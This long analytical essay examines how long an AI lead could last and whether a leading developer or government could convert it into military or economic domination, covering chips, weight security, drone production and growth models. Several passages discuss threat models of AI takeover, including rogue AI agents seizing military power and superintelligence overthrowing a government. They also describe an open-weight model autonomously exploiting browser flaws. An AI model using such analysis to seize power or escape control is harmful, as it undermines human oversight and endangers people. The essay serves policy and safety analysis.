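The gap between the top companies' public models is very small. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week after Fable 5.2's release, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's model at the top of the index.

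Pairing a follower's model with an earlier model in Epoch AI's data that scored about the same gives an estimate of how far behind the follower is in time.

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026): 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026): 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025): 153.4 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba, closed, May 2026): 153.2 | 6 months |
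| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025): 153.4 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight, June 2026): 152.7 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025): 150.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, open-weight, April 2026): 149.7 | 8½ months |

The last three followers are Chinese, so in the first half of 2026 the gap between the United States and China was about the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. These lags are rough, since Epoch's range for GLM-5.2 runs from 149 to nearly 160 and a difference of a few points would change the estimated lag by months.

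The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models within the year. But in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, still scored about 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. In May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max was also about 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Chinese companies had neither closed the gap nor fallen further behind, which fits poorly with both the view that followers will soon draw level and the view that the leaders are already pulling away.

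A single score can hide differences that would matter to a controller. The index puts Fable 5 only 2.4 points above the standard version of GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that they scored 88% and about 75% on very hard mathematics. A company could have a similar lead in hacking or weapons design while scoring about the same as its rivals overall. The scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model its owner can run. And a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

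The largest omission is models that companies keep to themselves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published some of Anthropic's internal figures in December. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the post from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which run somewhat higher than Epoch's:

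| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (public) | November 2026 | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (public) | November 2026 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 |

On these figures, what OpenAI was selling in November was about as good as what Anthropic had in-house in August. The comparison favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, for which Anthropic has no index score. The public gap between the two companies was about a week, but the private gap could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

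The November model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, almost as much as the 8-point gap between the best American and Chinese public models in the spring, although the two scales differ. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares this lead to the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, two earlier Anthropic releases, and a reader replied that it was on trend. So Anthropic kept a useful lead secret, but its progress had not suddenly broken from the pace that outsiders could already see.

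### Chips and export controls

The United States has a much larger advantage in chips than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

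However, one site is a poor guide to how much computing power a country's companies can use. Through foreign cloud services, China has access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. That is roughly twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and it is forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China also has buildings and electricity for more chips, although many of its data centres do ordinary computing. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen.

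American export controls are the main reason that China is short of advanced AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. By then, the performance of each chip would increasingly limit Huawei's output, and that is harder to fix by smuggling.

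A government can also give this advantage away. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has lately tried to protect the advantage instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter from late November, describes the government and American AI companies acting that month against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the distillation of American models. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months, a little below the lags in Epoch's data, and forecasts that it will stretch to nine, though the restrictions have barely started.

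### If better methods matter more than bigger runs

According to Kaplan's post, better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, and Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above that size.

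This helps a follower with few chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the 81,000 H100 equivalents at Horinger worked at 40% of that speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may show how little computation a follower needs. It scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, it used about a seventh as much training computation, though Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

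backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws a worrying conclusion for international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors who watch the largest clusters of chips. If a frontier model needs only 10^26 operations, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying, pointed out that "most" of the Claude models need not include the strongest. Mythos and Fable may have taken more.

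The five-week estimate also assumes that the follower knows the leader's methods. Suppose that these are ten times as efficient as the published ones. A follower that knew only the published methods would need 10^27 operations to get the same result, which would take Horinger almost a year. Learning the leader's methods would then speed it up as much as adding nine more sites of the same size. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also acknowledged that disclosing even the rough size of the training runs hurt the company competitively, and rivals now know that there are efficient methods to find.

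Some algorithmic secrets are less useful to rivals with little compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In its made-up example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A university limited to the smaller run would gain little by stealing it. But such methods give a leading American developer little protection against Chinese rivals, because Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro already took about 10^25 operations.

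Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments, produce training data and train models by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A shortage of chips may therefore limit a follower's ability to discover good methods more than its ability to apply them. If so, the country with fewer chips gains most from stealing methods, and unless AI companies have good security, export controls would protect much less of a lead than you would expect from the chip figures.

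### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a company's protection by the strongest attacker that it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
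| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

A controller who hoped to dominate other great powers would need level 5, because their governments would make stealing the weights a top priority if they believed that whoever held them could rule the world. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach this level and would need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's published standard is well short of it. The safeguards the company adopted in May 2025 aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not governments that specifically target Anthropic or the most sophisticated insiders. That puts the safeguards at about level 3 or slightly below. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment.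 Six weeks is nearly as long as the lag between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table of public models, so a leader may have to use up much of its lead protecting it.

No such standard can show whether a theft has already happened. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and could run it internally, where no index would measure it. The measured gap between the United States and China therefore reflects only what each side's companies have chosen to show.

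### Mythos Preview, a capability that one company had first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

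The exclusive period for general ability was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index. In Kaplan's figures, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview also have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and Anthropic was selling a similar model to the public within about two months.

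Anthropic restricted the more dangerous versions of its models for longer. It has continued to release its strongest models in pairs. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November the company sold Fable 5.2 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.2, the version without the safeguards, for vetted groups.

By then, people could get some of the withheld skill without anyone's permission. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, attacked recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. Developers often publish security fixes before users receive them. The model used these fixes to find the flaws they repaired, then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It broke six versions for about $1,000 each, with no human input. Attackers had previously needed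 a lot of time and expertise to do this, or special access to a frontier model. Everlyn and colleagues mentioned GLM 5.3 in late September, so it came out less than six months after Anthropic's announcement.

GLM 5.3 had not matched all of Mythos Preview's abilities. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding a flaw nobody knows about, and Epoch's researchers could not repeat the result on Google's Chrome browser. Still, in the autumn an attacker could download some of the capabilities that only Anthropic's chosen partners had been able to use in the spring.

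The case suggests that a lead in one dangerous skill lasts months at the pace of AI progress in 2026. It is weaker evidence about a controller who wanted to dominate. Anthropic announced what it had, shared it with other large companies and sold a closely related model to the public, whereas such a controller would have told nobody and used the months to attack.

### Would leaks stop once AI did the research?

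Kokotajlo doubted that leaks would speed up along with research. A stronger claim is that leaks would nearly stop. Once AIs did the research, few people would know anything worth leaking. A human spy could not get a job among AIs in a data centre, the AIs would not leave for a competitor, and aligned ones would keep whatever secrets their controller wanted kept. The leader's AI might also defend its computers better than a rival's weaker AI could attack them. Any secrets that did leak would also go out of date faster. If research ran at ten times the old pace, a six-month-old secret would be behind by as much progress as once took 60 months.

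This argument is persuasive about spies and departing staff, at least once automation is nearly complete. According to METR, Anthropic had not reached that point in October 2026. A company may also choose to keep people involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting independent evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. A leader that sent everyone away to protect its secrets would give up human oversight of its research, and the departures would be hard to hide.

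Losing access to leaks would hardly slow a follower only three months behind, because it would already have discovered for itself what a six-month-old leak described. The loss would hurt followers much further back, whose people would be trying at human speed to understand what the leader's AIs had done. Automation may therefore protect a leader well against most of the world but give it little protection from its nearest competitor, which is the one most able to stop it.

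Distillation doesn't need an informant either, and followers could use it for as long as the leader sold access to its best AI. A leader could refuse to sell, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and its customers would turn to the next-best company. It might accept those losses for a few months if it expected to be far ahead by then, but sustaining them for years would be much harder.

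Stealing a model's weights would become more valuable once AIs do the research. A thief who copies a model built by human researchers doesn't get the people who know how to improve it, but AI researchers' skill is in their weights, and their records of past experiments are probably in files on the same network. One successful theft could therefore give a rival both the leader's best model and a copy of its research team. The rival's chips would limit how much it could do with them, because with a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many of the stolen researchers.

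## How factories, armies and institutions slow a controller down

A country that has fallen behind in AI may still be safe for a while if the leader needs years to turn its plans into weapons or wealth. Even if a superintelligence designs a new combat drone in an afternoon, people or machines must still test the parts, find materials and power, build or convert factories, produce the drones, try them in the field and deliver them to units that know how to use them.

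Without AI, a weapons programme might take six years: two for design, two for factories and supplies, one for testing, and one for training and delivery. If AI reduced the design stage to nothing, the programme would still take four years, so it would run only one and a half times as fast. If AI also halved every other stage, it would take two years, which is longer than the nine months or so that the capability gap stayed at its widest in the worked example of a three-month lead.

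### What more intelligence can shorten

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit how much a task benefits from more intelligence. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Some questions need data that nobody has yet. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits get in the way of many plans, and the laws of physics rule out others. Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because clever researchers eventually find ways round many of these limits. They might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what once required experiments on live animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly think that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

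These are estimates of how fast discoveries would come. Drug development shows how long the later stages can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but clinical trials of any new drug still take years. Some of that time is due to regulation, which a controller developing a weapon could ignore, and some is spent waiting to see what happens to patients.

A lack of materials can delay a plan for much longer. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because governments can withhold enriched uranium and precision machinery. A superintelligence might find a design that needs less of a scarce material, but the substitutes would need suppliers too. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler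 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that Ukraine has worked for years to stop using Chinese drone parts and still has not finished.

Energy and machinery can run short together. Blue Water Autonomy, a company that builds crewless ships, told Steckler that it competes with data-centre builders for Caterpillar's production lines, because the same engines power its ships and data centres' generators. A controller who wanted more computing power and more warships would have to choose between them until Caterpillar or another manufacturer could make more engines.

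Production time depends heavily on how people organise the work. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline of August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them a munition that costs about $100,000 each. That same summer SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied an Iranian design, so little of its speed came from inventing something new. A superintelligent manager might find many similar ways to save time, though nobody yet knows whether SpektreWorks can produce the drone in large numbers.

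Testing times vary just as much. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a crewless system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks, without superintelligence. It can move quickly because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. Northrop Grumman won the contract for the US Navy's Fire Scout, a crewless helicopter, in 2012. The helicopter flew a year later but was not ready for operations until 2019. Simulations could replace some test flights. However, if a simulation leaves out something that matters in combat, such as a new kind of jamming, even a superintelligence may not discover the omission without a field test.

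Even a finished, proven weapon takes time to deploy. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters. The first arrived 15 months later, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. Better instruction might have shortened the training, but the pilots would still have had to practise.

### The case that adoption takes decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each of these can only go so fast, so a sudden improvement in methods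 need not bring a sudden change in the world.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electric power made little visible difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Another of their examples is the self-driving car. Its developers used a cycle of practice and improvement similar to that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but they needed more than two decades because they could not let the cars crash as often as AlphaZero lost.

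Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But they also reject the usual conception of superintelligence. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Anyone who grants that superintelligence is possible may doubt both predictions. If they are wrong about persuasion, a controller could win people's cooperation much faster than past reformers did.

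The essay leaves out military AI, and most of its evidence comes from markets and public services, where many people and firms decide separately whether to change. A controller needs only its own organisation to change, and can order it to. In 2026 the Pentagon showed how fast orders can work. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), the department launched an internal AI platform 54 days after the order to do so, and about six months later it had 1.7 million active users, over 42% of the department's people.

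User numbers are a poor measure of how much has changed, though. By 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has removed many of its own rules against adopting AI and now faces the harder task of building the policies, workforce and infrastructure for broad use.

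Software companies face few physical obstacles, but working faster doesn't necessarily bring them faster results. Writing code is only part of releasing a program, and customers have only so much time to try new ones. But a controller might care less about customers, and a superintelligence that also did the reviewing and testing could remove much of the delay before release.

The sceptics have since become more precise about when their argument applies. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Step 2 of the argument for a ban concerns a world in which such a discontinuity may already have happened. Narayanan does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

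Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise people who think superintelligence will eliminate every bottleneck, citing the prediction of a century's progress in a few years and linking to Amodei's essay. Amodei's position is closer to theirs than this suggests, because he also lists bottlenecks and disagrees mainly about how quickly people can get round them. Kapoor and colleagues also say that identifying a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new drugs, the next question is whether anyone could make the trials faster. A controller with a superintelligence would ask the same question about every stage of its plan.

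Amodei does not think the limits rule out military domination. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that a swarm of millions or billions of AI-controlled drones could be an unbeatable army, though someone would have to build the drones first.

### Why armies change slowly

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues against the idea that rogue AI agents could seize military power, including Cotra's scenario in which governments and armies come to depend on one company's systems. Jake Steckler, an AI governance researcher at GovAI who previously commanded a company of attack helicopters and drones in the US Army, sees three routes for such an AI: taking over the existing arsenal, building its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into telling their forces to stand down.

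Steckler points out that the US military has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate nearly all of this equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that the military calls "AI-enabled" still have human pilots and need a launch crew.

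An AI could seize the arsenal remotely only if the military first replaced much of it with autonomous machines, and Steckler expects that to take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler concedes that a powerful superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks takeover is improbable because the AI would have to overcome them all, and the small chances multiply. That reasoning works best if the obstacles are independent. With five independent obstacles and an even chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all five is about 3%. But an AI that could overcome the hardest obstacle would probably overcome most of the others, and then the overall chance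 could be close to 50%.

The Carnegie study identifies eight barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its main example. Steckler also considers which barriers would survive a total war against an equal such as China. He is writing about the AI of 2026, so the last column of the table is an inference about a much stronger system.

| Barrier | In a total war, according to Steckler | What a superintelligence could add |
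|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Money and talent help, except perhaps with the hardest | A great deal, mainly in design |
| Cultural inertia | Lasts until officers see what old methods cost | Little, until it has results to show |
| Bureaucratic processes | Speed up | Faster paperwork and planning |
| Political obstacles | Among the first to fall | Little beyond what an emergency does |
| Industrial challenges | Output rises, but missing components stay missing | Designs that need fewer scarce parts |
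| Testing and evaluation | Speeds up, but some minimum standard remains | Better simulations, with fewer field trials |
| Integration into units | Remains highly complex | Better plans and training |
| Human oversight | Some approvals speed up | Nothing, unless commanders give up decisions |

American drone makers would still lack rare earth minerals, batteries and older types of chip, for which they depend heavily on China. Steckler thinks even wartime urgency could not easily make up for these shortages without years of earlier investment. He also notes that haste carries risks. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War, before it had finished testing, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

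### Obstacles that also bind a lawful commander

Some of Steckler's obstacles largely disappear for a controller. A rogue AI has to steal or build everything it uses, while a controller can hire engineers, buy factories and, if it heads a government, give lawful orders to an army. Crewed, offline tanks are very hard to hack, but a president can order the crews to drive them, which makes the old equipment an asset. The outcome then depends on whether the crews obey, which is a question about checks inside the country.

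A company has no such authority. It can hire people and buy almost anything on the open market, but it would have to win over the crews, sell its AI to the government, or build an arsenal where officials could see it.

A president can also waive many procedures. The Replicator team blamed much of its failure on having to use the armed services' ordinary contracts. The United States set up the War Production Board, which had sweeping powers over industry, within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A controller who could declare an emergency might therefore remove the bureaucratic and political barriers without a war, though Congress would still control the money.

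Shortages of materials, the time it takes to build a factory, the need to train people on new equipment, and officers' distrust slow every controller down. A US Navy officer told Steckler that in 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A lawful commander can order captains to install software, but it is harder to make them rely on it.

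Weapons also have to work where a superintelligence may be unable to reach them. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none. A drone that loses its link to the data centre can use only the model it carries. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on hardware small enough for a drone than in the laboratory. A superintelligence could design better small models, but a drone's battery would still limit how much computing they could do.

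Full automation would remove the need for both crews and trust. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient once they can run factories, mines, chip plants and robots without any human labour and keep growing in number. Until AI reaches that point, a controller needs cooperation from a great many people who could refuse. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will free rulers from this dependence. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

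### Making existing machines and workers more useful

People who expect a fast transformation reply that the controller need not wait for new factories, because software can improve existing equipment. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and Steckler cites the think tank CSIS's finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, at least three and a half times as many drones from a fleet of the same size reach their targets, although the strikes are still imprecise.

 

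The American war with Iran suggests that something else eventually limits such gains. An official whom Steckler cites said that computer vision in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, roughly 340 a day, so finding targets evidently no longer limited the campaign. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

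AI could also direct human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The AI would redesign products and factories and tell people, step by step, how to do jobs they had no training for. Managers and engineers would no longer be scarce, and a factory could run around the clock. But the workers would have to accept the instructions, and the mines and power plants supplying the factories would have to expand too.

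In 2014, Paul Christiano doubted that a small team could outcompete the rest of the world. He now sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also argues that people could have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, a controller might not need its own industrial base to take over a country.

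### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to follow a period in which AI directs human workers. They estimate that factories could then copy themselves, including the robots and supporting infrastructure, about once a year. This assumes existing physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking and robots doing all the manual work. Much later, they think, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. That estimate relies on analogies with living things and on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew.

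The doubling time determines how much advantage a short lead gives. The table compares a leader with a follower that starts three months later from the same industrial base and grows equally fast.

| Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Leader's industry relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years | 2 times |
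| 2 weeks | Just under 7 weeks | 20 weeks | About 90 times |

If industry doubled every year, as estimated, a three-month lead would give the controller only 20% more industry than its rival, which is hardly enough for conquest. The same lead would be overwhelming if industry doubled every two weeks, but growth that fast depends on machines that nobody has built.

The slowest essential component sets the pace of the whole loop. Suppose that robots, motors and buildings could double every year, but the supply of chips grew by only 30% a year. Once the spare chips ran out, the robot population could grow by only 30% a year and would take more than two and a half years to double. Designs that used fewer chips per robot could stretch the supply. To sustain this growth, the controller would also have to put nearly everything the factories made into building more factories, so every drone or tank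 would slow it.

Before any of this can begin, robots must be able to do most of the manual work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots at roughly human speed in simple tasks such as folding laundry by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027, which might speed up robotics a great deal.

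### When a delay is long enough

Most of these bottlenecks would only delay a controller, who could eventually build factories, train soldiers on new equipment and find substitutes for scarce materials. The limits set by physics are permanent, but they allow far more powerful weapons than anyone has today. A delay can still prevent an advantage if rivals use the time to catch up.

Suppose a leader and a follower three months behind both need three years to turn a design into a working arsenal. The leader still finishes three months earlier, so the delay does not shorten its lead. But the follower's AI becomes capable of producing the same design 33 months before the leader's arsenal is ready, and the follower could use that time to work on defences or weapons of its own. It may also learn what to prepare for, since large factories, like data centres, are visible in satellite images.

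The follower may finish first. If it started three months later but its industry could do in 30 months what takes the leader 36, it would have its arsenal three months before the leader. This is a realistic worry for the United States, because Chinese companies supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones. A lead in AI could therefore help a country less if it depends on its rival for parts than if it makes its own.

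The delay protects rivals much less if they cannot catch up. In the earlier example of a follower with fewer chips, the leader ended up 15 months ahead. If their industries were equal, the leader would have its new arsenal for 15 months before the follower had anything similar, and could use its existing arsenal in the meantime. The follower would still have its older weapons, including any nuclear ones.

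Progress by foreign rivals also does little to help people in the controller's own country. A head of government who wants to dominate them already has police, soldiers, tax records and prisons, and may need AI mainly for planning and surveillance. Those uses require software and obedient officials but few new factories.

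## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A controller who wants to dominate other countries may not have to fight them. A country that produced 99% of the world's output could outspend everyone else on anything, including weapons. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could reach such a position through growth alone. He thinks it probably could, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country from outgrowing them.

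### Why growth must speed up with size

World output has lately grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same. An economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size a century later, even if both double every month. AI could therefore make the whole world grow very fast without giving any country a larger share.

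Shares do change if bigger economies grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005 per year. The larger initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%.

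| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower always reaches each level of output 16 years and 8 months after the leader. As with accelerating AI research, this constant lag becomes an enormous gap in output. In the equation, the leader's output also becomes infinite after 33 years and 4 months, so the equation can describe only a period before physical limits constrain growth.

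Growth of this kind may have happened before, which is the reason to expect it again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth rose from about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a country can turn extra output directly into more AI workers and robots.

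### Trade, and the need for more than half

The example assumes that the two economies don't interact. If they traded and shared technology so fully that they grew as one economy, their growth would depend on their joint output of 100 and start at 5% a year. Their shares would stay at 60 to 40. After 18 years they would have 600 and 400, compared with about 130 and 63 if each had grown alone. A leader that cuts itself off in order to dominate gives up a lot of wealth in the meantime.

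Davidson's first objection to his own argument concerns trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. He replies that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could still win, because it could refuse to trade and grow faster than the rest combined. He doubts that the United States could get past half by bargaining. While it is the smaller party, it would lose by refusing to trade, so other countries have little reason to accept terms that shrink their share.

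A country might instead outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. He is multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot rise eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The method is fair because Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8%, and when a share is that small, the share and the ratio grow by nearly the same factor.

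The forecast is weak, though. Britain's gain took 400 years, from 1500 to 1900, and left it with 8% of the world economy, well short of the half that the argument requires. The same calculation would also raise China from a fifth of world output to two thirds, and two countries cannot both have a majority.

A bloc of countries might already be large enough. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. If Australia left, taking its 1.5%, the bloc would fall below half unless it found another member or its lead in AI had already raised its share.

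### Doing without foreign suppliers

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips are made with lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and many other steps in their production happen in different countries. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what its suppliers know.

Davidson answers that the rest of the world would suffer too. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. And if economies were doubling very quickly, the leader would soon recover. An economy that had shrunk by two-thirds would need about 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take 19 months at one doubling a year but just over three weeks at one every two weeks.

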